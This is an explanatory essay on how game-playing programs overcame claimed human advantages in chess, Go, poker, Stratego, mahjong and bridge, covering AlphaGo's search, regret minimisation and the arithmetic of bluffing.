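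Chess programs were already improving. In 1967 the mathematician Seymour Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it beat him easily. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reports that a newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus complained that this misquoted him, because he had stated a fact about existing programs, not made a prediction.

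That defence is fair to the one sentence but not to the rest. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. If it was not significant, because it was no champion, then Dreyfus had no grounds for calling people deluded who hoped only for ordinary human competence. Mac Hack's standard was still modest. Fischer annotated one of its wins for *Boys' Life* and called its opponent's play a disgrace to the human race.

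### Papert's reply

Papert's memo is as rude as Dreyfus's paper, but it contains several good arguments. In one of them, Papert wrote that "Being-human simply does not feel like being-a-computer", but that the way thinking feels tells us little about how the brain works and nothing about how a machine must work to get the same result. For example, a person looking at a clear blue sky does not sense the separate cells in the retina.

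He also denied that the circular definition of danger was a real obstacle. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each number depends on the other, yet x = 100 and y = 1 solves both. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number, for example, is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the chain stops at zero. Chess programmers avoided the circle another way, by having their programs play out the captures at the end of each line until none were left, then check whether a threatened piece had been lost.

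Papert called Dreyfus's underlying mistake the "unthinkable fallacy," which is concluding that no procedure exists because one cannot think of one. Papert also accused Dreyfus of comparing computers with a superhuman human. Dreyfus complained that a program that left out some possibly relevant factors would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but people leave out relevant factors too.

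The comparison with checkers weakens Dreyfus's argument the most, because he had counted checkers among the games that computers could handle. He thought checkers programs could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert pointed out that they could not, and that everything Dreyfus had written about perceiving the board as a whole applied to checkers too. Arthur Samuel's program nevertheless played checkers well without imitating human thought. Checkers has about seven legal moves per turn and chess about thirty, which is a difference of degree. Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

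However, Dreyfus correctly saw that the programs of his time had no equivalent of a player's intuitive sense of a position, and he doubted that programmers could supply one by writing down rules. His doubt held up for decades in Go, where programs built on handwritten patterns, such as David Fotland's, remained weak. Dreyfus also quoted a remark by two researchers in pattern recognition, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, that no existing program could generate its own features, meaning the properties of the input that it checks for. Later programs overcame this limitation by learning.

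His mistake was to blame the digital computer. He cited Claude Shannon's suggestion that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new type of machine that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. Shannon's description fits modern neural networks quite well, but they run on digital computers.

Dreyfus also observed in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, those without them had done as well or better, and he listed chess among the examples. He used this against Simon but missed the implication that plain search might one day be enough to win.

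### Skill that nobody could explain

Levy had a better record than most forecasters. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. In early 2016, in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he gave two reasons why he had expected no program to reach world-champion level at Go until about 2035. The first was the number of possible moves. The second was that strong Go players will say one side is ahead because its stones have "better shape", but cannot define good shape or put a number on it. Levy had not met this problem in any other strategy game, and he asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge from experts.

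Levy's argument is much stronger than Kasparov's. He identified a specific obstacle that had held Go programs back and gave a date that events could test, without claiming that machines were incapable of judgement. But he assumed that knowledge could enter a program only if an expert explained it and a programmer wrote it down. His forecast was off by about nineteen years. By the time he published the article, AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, and he admitted that he had been wrong.

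### What experts recognise

Psychologists had learned a lot about chess intuition long before 2016. In research published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters examined better moves than good club players did, but not many more of them, and they did not look much further ahead. When de Groot showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory, masters got nearly every piece right and weaker players far fewer.

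In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test with both real and random positions. After five seconds with a position from a real game, a master could replace about sixteen pieces correctly, a good club player about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner, and all three could replace only a few. The master remembered real positions better because he saw them as a handful of familiar groups, which Chase and Simon called *chunks*, while the beginner saw two dozen separate pieces. He did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of chunks, learned over years of play.

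Later work found that masters do keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. In 1982, Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds found that stronger players chose better moves even in positions they remembered no better than weaker players did. Recognition therefore cannot account for all of chess skill, and masters also evaluate and calculate better.

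Chunks nevertheless explain much of what Dreyfus had described. The player zeroes in on the undefended rook because he has seen thousands of similar arrangements and knows what usually matters in them. Chunks also explain Levy's difficulty, since people are generally bad at explaining what they recognise. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. If intuition is largely recognition learned from examples, a machine might learn it from examples too.

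### Two ways round the obstacle

In 1989, Winter suggested that Kasparov's forecast might depend on whether programmers taught computers to judge long-term plans or computers came to calculate so well that their inability to plan hardly mattered. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 through calculation.

By then, a backgammon program had already learned judgement. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon around a *neural network*, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network estimated each side's chances from a description of the board. The program improved by playing against itself and comparing successive estimates. If it gave White a 50 per cent chance of winning and then 60 per cent a move later, it adjusted its weights to raise the earlier estimate slightly, because estimates made closer to the end of the game are usually more accurate. At the end of the game, it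 used the actual result in place of a later estimate.

Tesauro's backgammon network started with random weights and played randomly at first. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the network reached a strong intermediate level with only a raw description of the board as input. It came extremely close to the best human players after Tesauro added hand-designed features, so its strength still depended partly on human knowledge. But leading players also adopted some of its unusual opening ideas, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, which says the program had played 1.5 million games against itself by 1993.

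TD-Gammon showed that a program can have good judgement without an expert explaining it. Levy, who had worked on computer backgammon, still had reasons to doubt that the method would carry over to Go. Dice help a backgammon program learn by pushing it into a wide variety of positions, and Go has no dice. Researchers had also tried similar methods in Go but reached only a weak amateur level on small boards.

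### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo had one network for choosing moves and another for judging positions. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues describe training the first, the *policy network*, which gives every legal move a probability. They took 30 million positions from games between strong players on a Go server and adjusted the weights so that the human's move became more likely. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human's 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier result from other groups and less than 1 per cent for a random guess.

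The prepared information that the team had given the network about each position made little difference. With only the board and the recent moves, the network still matched 55.7 per cent of human choices. Nobody had explained good shape to it, but it had learned from players' moves, which contained knowledge that the players could not put into words.

The policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the training made it more likely to play the moves it had made in games it won. The improved version beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead, it won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a strong program that played out 100,000 simulated games before each move. Earlier networks that had learned only from human games had won 11 per cent.

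The team first trained the *value network*, which estimates who will win from a position, on complete human games. This failed because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised who had won each game. Its error on new positions was about twice its error on the positions it had trained on. The team then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The two errors were now almost equal, so the network was no longer memorising. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the full policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

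### One position, step by step

The two networks guide a tree search like the one in earlier Go programs. Suppose AlphaGo is playing Black and has to move. The numbers in this example are invented and the formula is slightly simplified, but the steps are AlphaGo's.

1. The policy network gives move A a probability of 40 per cent and move B 30 per cent. No other move gets more than 5 per cent.
2. AlphaGo adds each move's average result so far to a bonus, and tries the move with the highest total. The bonus starts out equal to the probability. There are no results yet, so A leads with 0.40.
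3. AlphaGo scores the position after A on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. The value network gives +0.04. A much faster and cruder policy then plays the game to its end, and Black loses, which counts as −1. The average of the two scores is −0.48.
4. The bonus shrinks each time AlphaGo tries a move. After one try, A's has halved to 0.20, so A's total is −0.28. B still has 0.30, so AlphaGo tries B.
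5. After B, the value network gives +0.20 and Black wins the fast game, for an average of +0.60. With its halved bonus, B's total is 0.75, and AlphaGo goes on exploring it.

AlphaGo uses the same rule to choose White's replies and Black's answers to them, so it searches deepest along the moves the networks rate highest. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. A move with a probability of one in a thousand starts with a bonus of 0.001, so AlphaGo will not try it unless the higher-rated moves turn out badly or the search becomes very long.

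Silver and colleagues illustrate the process with a position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion. AlphaGo chose a move and predicted his reply. Fan Hui played a different move, but said after the game that he preferred the reply AlphaGo had predicted.

AlphaGo's policy network does roughly what Dreyfus called zeroing in, and its search does the counting out. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Within the search, the original policy network, which had learned only from human games, worked better than the improved version. The team attributed this to people considering a range of promising moves, whereas the improved network concentrated on a single best one.

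### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so critics could still object that it had only borrowed human intuition. DeepMind answered this objection in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely through self-play, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It played better than a network trained on human games but was worse at predicting professionals' moves, so it had learned to judge positions somewhat differently from people.

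AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. In a thousand-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Twenty years after Deep Blue, a program that evaluated positions better could beat one that calculated a thousand times faster. Stockfish's programmers added a small neural network to its evaluation function in 2020.

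Chess networks have also become strong without any search. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Anian Ruoss trained a network on Stockfish's scores for positions from ten million human games. The network played by rating each legal move once and choosing the best, and it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games. It had enough chess judgement to play at that level without calculating, but it learned that judgement from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching ahead, so the result leaves open whether such judgement can arise without calculation.

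### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People might be able to learn from AlphaZero if its judgement differs from theirs. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. The researchers looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that went with particular plans. They kept those that were missing from human games and that they could teach to another network, then chose chess positions to illustrate each one.

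Each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of these positions, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same ideas. Here are the numbers of positions in which they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four players together scored 13 out of 52 before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 out of 52 afterwards. All four improved, but the experiment was small and had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing those lines. The second set of positions may also have been easier.

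Two of the positions show what the grandmasters were learning. In one, the grandmaster brought a bishop out to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere more aggressive, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king, which in one line made it worth giving up the queen. In another position, AlphaZero advanced a pawn in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster described as "not natural". Chess teachers tell beginners to get the king to safety early, and Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero could find such plans because it had never learned such rules.

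AlphaZero could not explain its ideas any better than Go players could explain good shape. The grandmasters learned them from examples, as AlphaGo had learned from human games. But their old habits were hard to break, and in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

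## The argument from hidden information

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, but card players cannot see each other's hands. A program that wins by looking ahead from the current position seems to have nowhere to start if it does not know that position. In early 2016, after news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, Engelking's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble* called ten-player no-limit poker "the final vestige of our recreational supremacy". The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Engelking that games with chance and incomplete information were the hardest for machines.

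Strong card players had long had a low opinion of programs. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011; first published in 2001), a paper about Ginsberg's bridge program, repeats two of their remarks. Bob Hamman, a seven-time world champion, said of bridge programs in 1994, "They would have to improve to be hopeless." Howard Lederer, a world champion at Texas hold'em in 1996, expected to beat any existing poker program after five minutes' play. Ginsberg agreed that the programs of the time were extremely weak.

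By 2016, however, the argument had already failed for two-player limit hold'em. The program Polaris had beaten specialists at that game in 2008, and Cepheus had essentially solved it in 2015. No-limit poker still supported the argument, because professionals had beaten the best program only months earlier.

### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

The obvious way to adapt a chess program to card games is to guess the hidden cards. The program deals them at random many times, in ways that fit what has happened so far, scores each possible play in each deal as if everyone could see all the cards, and chooses the play with the best average score. David Levy suggested this for bridge in 1989, and Ginsberg's GIB was the first serious program to do it.

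Ginsberg explains the problem with an example. Suppose a player needs to know which opponent holds a missing queen. He can play as if West has it or as if East has it, and either plan works half the time. He can also put off the guess, or use a clever plan that works wherever the queen is. All the cards are visible in every deal the program samples, so a delayed guess is always right. The program therefore scores putting off the guess at 100 per cent, the same as the clever plan, and picks between them at random.

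Better sampling would not solve a deeper problem, which the computer scientists Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm illustrate with a coin-tossing game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). The same game can be played with a card. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and only she looks at it. She can stop, in which case Bob pays her 50p if the card is red and she pays him 50p if it is black. Or she can play on, and Bob guesses the colour. If he is right, she pays him £1, and if he is wrong, he pays her £1.

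Suppose Ann plays on equally often with red and with black. When Bob has to guess, each colour is equally likely, so looking ahead from his position shows that he will break even on average with either guess. But if he always says black, Ann can earn an average of 25p a game by playing on with every red card and stopping with every black one. If he always says red, she can earn an average of 75p. Even if he tosses a coin, she can average 25p by stopping with red and playing on with black.

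Bob is safe only if he says red a quarter of the time and black three-quarters. Playing on then earns Ann 50p on average with red and costs her 50p with black, the same as she gets by stopping. If the two payments for stopping were swapped, Bob would have to say red three-quarters of the time instead, even though his own choices and their payoffs would be the same. His best play depends on an option Ann has already turned down, because it affects which cards she plays on with and what she expects him to infer. A chess player never needs to know what would have happened if the opponent had moved differently.

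Evaluation functions have a related weakness. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double when either player throws scissors. At equilibrium, each player throws rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against an opponent who does this, rock loses one point 40 per cent of the time and wins two points 20 per cent of the time, so it averages zero, as do paper and scissors. An evaluation function could therefore score all three throws perfectly without showing a program that it should throw scissors half as often as rock.

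The sceptics were therefore right that the chess and Go methods would not carry over unchanged, but any who concluded that no other method would work were mistaken. By 2016, a method that did work had existed for nine years.

### Learning from regret

That method uses self-play to find how often a player should make each move, instead of looking for a single best move. It uses two ideas. One is the *information set*, the group of situations that look identical to the player who has to move. When Ann plays on, Bob's information set contains two situations, one with a red card and one with a black card. In two-player hold'em, a player who has just looked at his own two cards has an information set of 1,225 situations, one for each hand the opponent could hold. A player must use the same strategy in every situation in an information set because he cannot tell them apart.

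*Regret* is how much better another move would have done than the one the player made. In *regret matching*, a player adds up the regret for each move over all rounds so far and chooses moves at random, in proportion to their totals. The player ignores moves with negative totals, and if no total is positive, chooses all moves equally often. Neller and Lanctot (2013) work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, played for a dollar a round, in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. The third row below continues their example.

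| Round | Chance of rock, paper, scissors | What happens | Regret for rock, paper, scissors | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock loses to paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors loses to rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper loses to scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

In the first round the player lost a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is one dollar better, and scissors would have won a dollar, which is two dollars better. After the third round the totals are equal, so in the fourth the player will throw each shape with a one-third chance.

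That is the equilibrium, but he has reached it by accident and will leave it after the next round. An opponent who knew his totals could predict which moves he favours and beat him. The useful quantity is his average strategy, which so far is 17 per cent rock, 39 per cent paper and 44 per cent scissors. This is far from a third each, but if both players use regret matching, their averages approach an equilibrium as they play more rounds.

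The reason is that regret matching keeps total regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. If neither player could have gained more than a penny a round by making one fixed choice throughout, then neither can gain more than two pence a round by switching away from their average strategy. Halving the possible error takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee holds only for two players with opposed interests.

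Poker has a long sequence of decisions, and Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed how to apply the idea to each of them separately. Their method, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, repeats the following steps:

1. Both players start with some strategy, such as choosing every move equally often.
2. At each information set, the program works out how well each move would do against the opponent's current strategy. It weights each hidden situation by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to produce it, as though the player had been trying to get there.
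3. It subtracts what the player's current mixture of moves earns, and adds the difference to that move's running total.
4. It sets the new strategy by regret matching and goes back to the second step, keeping an average of all the strategies so far.

In the card game, suppose Ann plays on with every red card and half of her black ones, while Bob guesses each colour half the time. Red reaches Bob with a weight of 1/2 and black with a weight of 1/4. Saying red would earn him 50p − 25p = 25p, and his present mixture earns nothing, so he adds 25p to his regret for red and subtracts 25p from his regret for black. On the next pass he always says red. Ann then has reason to stop with her red cards, which gives Bob reason to say black. Both players keep changing their strategies indefinitely, but Bob's average settles at one red guess for every three black.

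Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at each information set, so reducing the regret at each set is enough to limit the total. They used this method to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em with up to 10¹² states, a hundred times more than anyone had managed before.

### From limit to no-limit

Cepheus applied an improved form of the method to the whole of two-player limit hold'em. It reset every negative total to zero, so that a move that did badly at first could quickly come back into use. Bowling and colleagues ran 4,800 processor cores for 68 days and made 1,579 passes through the game. By the end, even a perfect opponent could win only about a tenth of a big blind per 100 hands against the strategy. The *big blind* is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing any shared cards.

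No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to go through one by one. Claudico, a program from Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University, used a simplified version of the game that treated similar hands as the same and allowed only a few bet sizes. In the spring of 2015 it played 80,000 hands against four specialists in two-player poker: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The humans finished $732,713 ahead in chips. The university called this a statistical tie because luck could have produced the margin, but three of the four players were ahead.

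The next two programs looked ahead again, in a way that avoids Bob's mistake. DeepStack, from Michael Bowling's group in Alberta and colleagues in Prague, worked out a new strategy at every decision. It kept track of how likely each player was to hold every possible hand, and of what the opponent could have earned with each hand by playing differently earlier. A neural network estimated those earnings at the point where the search stopped. In the card game, Bob would remember that Ann could have stopped for +50p with red or −50p with black, which is all he needs to find his safe mixture. Bowling told Grossman, in *The Games A.I. Can Win*, that instead of solving one big poker game the program "solves millions of these little poker games".

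Libratus, the successor to Claudico, computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance. During play it computed a finer one, with similar safeguards, for the situation it had reached. Overnight it filled in parts of the rough strategy that its opponents' bets had shown to be weak. Les and Kim returned to play it in Pittsburgh in January 2017, with Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Betting sites put the odds at about 4 to 1 against the program. Over 120,000 hands it won $1,766,250 in chips, and each of the four players lost.

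| Program | Hands | Opponents | Program's result per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | Four two-player specialists | Lost 9.2 big blinds |
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 44,852 | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Won 49 big blinds |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 120,000 | Four two-player specialists | Won 14.7 big blinds |

DeepStack's margin is more than three times that of Libratus, but its opponents were weaker. They lost only about a third less than a player who folds every hand, who would lose 75 big blinds per 100 hands. Most of them did not specialise in the two-player game, and only 11 finished the 3,000 hands the researchers asked for. Libratus is better evidence because it beat specialists who had weeks to study it and money at stake. Two specialists also played each deal against Libratus, one from each side, which removed much of the luck.

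The bettors' mistake was understandable, since the previous program from the same university had lost twenty months earlier and they could not see how much the method had improved. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus also made aggressive bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time.

### Stratego, mahjong and the fog of war

Each poker player hides only two cards, so programs such as DeepStack and Libratus can keep a probability for each of the 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Gabriele Farina, who worked on the strongest Stratego program, says in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) that the poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting". People could therefore make the argument from hidden information again about Stratego, a harder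 game.

DeepMind's DeepNash made the first serious progress at Stratego in 2022. It learned by self-play, without search, and its builders adjusted the rewards so that the two sides settled towards an equilibrium instead of endlessly adapting to each other. It did well against experts online, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) judged in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the best humans were still stronger, despite an effort costing millions of dollars.

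Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. One network learned to propose moves and predict results, and another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves under each, and slightly raises the probability of the moves that do well. GIB also sampled the hidden cards, but it assumed that every player would then see all of them. In the games Ataraxos plays out, each side still chooses its moves using only what it can see.

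Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, whom another veteran called the best Stratego player ever, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. If the two were evenly matched, Niemeijer would lose at least 15 of 16 decisive games only about once in 3,900 tries. He had three weeks, payment for each win and draw, and a promise that the program would not adapt to him, so he had a fair chance to find a weakness. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

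Programs reached a high level at mahjong earlier. The game's four players draw and discard tiles, and mostly cannot see one another's hands. Microsoft trained its program Suphx on human games and then through self-play, at first showing it everyone's tiles and gradually withdrawing that information. By 2020, after 5,760 games on the Japanese server Tenhou, Suphx ranked above 99.99 per cent of the server's rated players. Tencent's LuckyJ later achieved a higher rating there. These are strong results against a large and skilled population, though neither company tested its program in a long match against named champions.

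Fog of war has not stopped machines from winning either. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players see only the territory near their own. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. In StarCraft, which also has fog of war, speed is an issue too.

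People still make the argument about new games. In June 2026 the Pokémon Company announced a $300,000 contest for programs that play its card game, and Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA s'attaque au jeu de cartes* (2026) described hidden information and chance as the real challenge. Those features do make the problem harder, but after Stratego they are weak grounds for expecting humans to stay ahead for long.

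### Bridge

Bridge is the major exception. Four players, in two partnerships, hold 13 cards each. The pairs first bid in an auction on how many tricks they undertake to win. Partners also use the bids as their main way of telling each other what they hold, and their opponents are entitled to know what the bids mean. The players then play the cards, with one hand of the pair that won the auction face up on the table.

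Bridge programs became good at card play first. At the 1998 world championships, GIB entered a contest of twelve difficult card-play problems against 34 of the world's best players. It led at halfway and finished twelfth. That year it also played a short match, with bidding, against Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, two of the world's best players. It lost by 6.4 points on the scale that bridge teams use, according to the lecture slides *GIB*. Ginsberg estimates that luck typically swings a single deal by about 5.5 points, so this match could not show who was better. He estimates the gap between an expert and the strongest players at about half a point per deal. Detecting a difference that small with reasonable confidence would take almost 500 deals.

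Another program, Jack, came close to strong human pairs at the full game of bridge. In matches published in 2005 and 2006, it played 196 deals against seven leading Dutch pairs, beat three of them and lost overall by 385 points to 359, a margin that luck could easily explain. But the American expert Phillip Martin then spent four years playing against Jack and won every contest by a large margin.

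In 2022 news reports announced that a machine had beaten bridge champions. NooK, from the French company NukkAI, had played 800 deals in 80 sets, and ZME Science (2022) reported that it did better than its human rivals in 67 of them. NooK and the eight world champions played the same cards separately against the same computer opponents, with the contract fixed in advance, so nobody bid. In *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022), Brown pointed out that bidding was the hardest part and called bridge "an unsolved challenge".

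Programs have since made progress on bidding, but only against other programs. Several groups have trained networks that outbid WBridge5, a repeated winner of the computer championship, but they scored each contract with a solver that sees all four hands, so their results leave out the card play. General methods can do much worse. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested algorithms developed with the help of language models against WBridge5 at the full game. The more cautious version lost by between 1,253 and 1,412 points a deal, while a pair that bids and makes an ordinary game contract scores between 400 and 620. In one run, another version kept raising the bidding to contracts it could not make. Those algorithms had to handle many games, so their failure is weak evidence of what a dedicated bridge project could achieve.

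As of December 2026, machines have outscored bridge champions at card play under restricted conditions, but none has beaten top players at the whole game in a public match. Hidden information alone is not a good explanation. A bridge player who sees only his own hand faces about 8 × 10¹⁶ possible deals of the other 39 cards, far fewer than the possible arrangements of pieces in Stratego. Partnership may matter more, since a program needs bids that its partner understands, and self-play can produce private conventions that no human partner would follow. Lack of effort probably matters too. Bridge has never attracted a project on the scale of AlphaGo or DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues have already used their method in Hanabi, where players cooperate with hidden cards, and in the Chinese card game dou dizhu, where two players team up against a third.

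The usual account, which The Spectator's *Bridge* (2017) follows, is that Mahmood bet £1 million in 1992 that computers would never beat a bridge team of his choosing. But Wignail's newspaper column *Can computers play bridge?* had already described him in May 1989 as offering a million pounds to anyone who could produce a computer that beat him. An undated Tech Monitor report has him and his partner as the opponents, and adds that judgement and psychology were "near impossible to duplicate on a computer". Mahmood withdrew the bet in 1996, two years before GIB appeared, because programs were improving faster than he had expected. Thirty years later, nobody has built a program that would clearly have won it.

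## The argument from psychology

Toby Walsh told Engelking in early 2016 that chance and hidden cards made poker hard for machines, and added that "there's a third feature: psychology." A poker player bluffs, and tries to tell from the others' behaviour whether they are bluffing. Engelking, who thought ten-player no-limit poker was the last game in which humans were supreme, counted reading opponents among the key skills of top players. He wrote that psychology, communication and collaboration were still difficult for machines.

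According to this argument, a bluff works only if the other player believes it, so a good bluffer has to know what other people believe. In games with alliances, a player also has to know whom to trust and how to be trusted. People learn this from their own hopes and fears and from living among others who have them. A machine might calculate how often a typical opponent bluffs, but it could hardly sense that a particular opponent, who has just lost a large pot, is bluffing now.

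### Bluffing as arithmetic

Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 chips in the pot and no more cards to come. Ann's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and Bob cannot tell which. She can bet 100 or check. If she checks, they compare hands. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 100 of his own.

If Ann bet only with winning hands, Bob would fold every time and her bets would earn her nothing. So she also has to bluff with some losing hands, and how many depends on what Bob gains by calling. When he calls, he wins the pot and her bet, 200 chips in all, if she is bluffing, and loses 100 if she is not. If a share *b* of her bets are bluffs, calling earns him 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) on average, which is zero when *b* is one third. If she bluffs less than that, Bob should always fold, and if she bluffs more, he should always call.

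How often Bob calls follows from Ann's choice in the same way. A bluff wins her 100 if he folds and loses her 100 if he calls. If he calls a share *c* of the time, a bluff earns 100(1 − *c*) − 100*c*, which is zero when *c* is one half. If he called less often, she would profit from bluffing with every losing hand.

So one third of Ann's bets should be bluffs, which means she should bet with all her winning hands and half her losing ones, and Bob should call half the time. These fractions depend only on the sizes of the bet and the pot, so neither player needs to know anything about the other's character. With a bet of 50, for example, a quarter of her bets should be bluffs and he should call two thirds of the time.

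This table shows how many chips Ann takes per hand on average, counting the pot as hers when she wins it:

| Ann's strategy | Bob always folds | Bob calls half the time | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Bluffs with half her losing hands | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bluffs with every losing hand | 100 | 75 | 50 |

A player gets 50 chips a hand if she never bluffs and Bob responds well. If she bluffs the right amount, she gets 75 whatever he does. When Bob calls half the time, the bluffs only break even, but they give him a reason to call, so she earns more from her winning hands. A program that learns poker by minimising regret therefore starts to bluff without anyone telling it to, because betting only with strong hands earns less.

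### What equilibrium play gives up

The middle row of the table shows Ann's equilibrium strategy. If she correctly read that Bob always folds, she could earn 100 chips a hand by betting every time, while the equilibrium strategy would earn her only 75. But betting every time is risky, because if Bob noticed and began to call every bet, she would earn only 50.

In this small game, Bob's calling habits don't affect what the equilibrium strategy earns. In full poker, players can make many mistakes that lose them chips even against an equilibrium player, such as calling with a hand too weak to beat a bluff. A program can therefore win steadily from people without working out what each of them does wrong.

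Brown and Sandholm observed in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that every program to have surpassed humans in a two-player game, from checkers to no-limit poker, had aimed at equilibrium play instead of looking for weaknesses in its opponents. Known methods of exploiting an opponent needed far more hands than a human needs to spot a weakness. Walsh was therefore right that people had a skill machines lacked, but programs could beat the best players without it. The skill may still earn a professional more than equilibrium play would at a table of weak players.

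### Why the guarantee needs two players

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average no longer holds when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm explain one reason with a game in which three lemonade sellers each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them, so sellers who each choose an equilibrium independently may not end up evenly spaced.

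On a ring marked like a clock face, one seller might plan for the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8, another for 1, 5 and 9, and the third for 2, 6 and 10. If they stand at 12, 5 and 10, each has followed an equilibrium, but the sellers at 10 and 12 are too close together and both would rather move. This cannot happen between two players with opposed interests, because any equilibrium strategy for one is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

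An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If two opponents change at once, a player who sticks to the equilibrium may lose. Computing an equilibrium is also much harder with three or more players. People who expected machines to take longer to beat humans at multiplayer poker than at the two-player game therefore had a good mathematical reason, apart from psychology.

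### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm gave up the guarantee and aimed instead to beat strong players consistently. Their program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em in the same two stages as Libratus, computing a rough strategy in advance and a finer one during play. It learned the rough strategy by playing against copies of itself, with no data from human games. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud-computing prices.

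When Pluribus worked out the finer strategy, it allowed for the other players changing how they played. At the point where its search stopped, each player could choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the rough strategy, or versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. A predictable plan would do badly against at least one of them. Pluribus used the same four for everyone and never adapted to the habits of a particular opponent.

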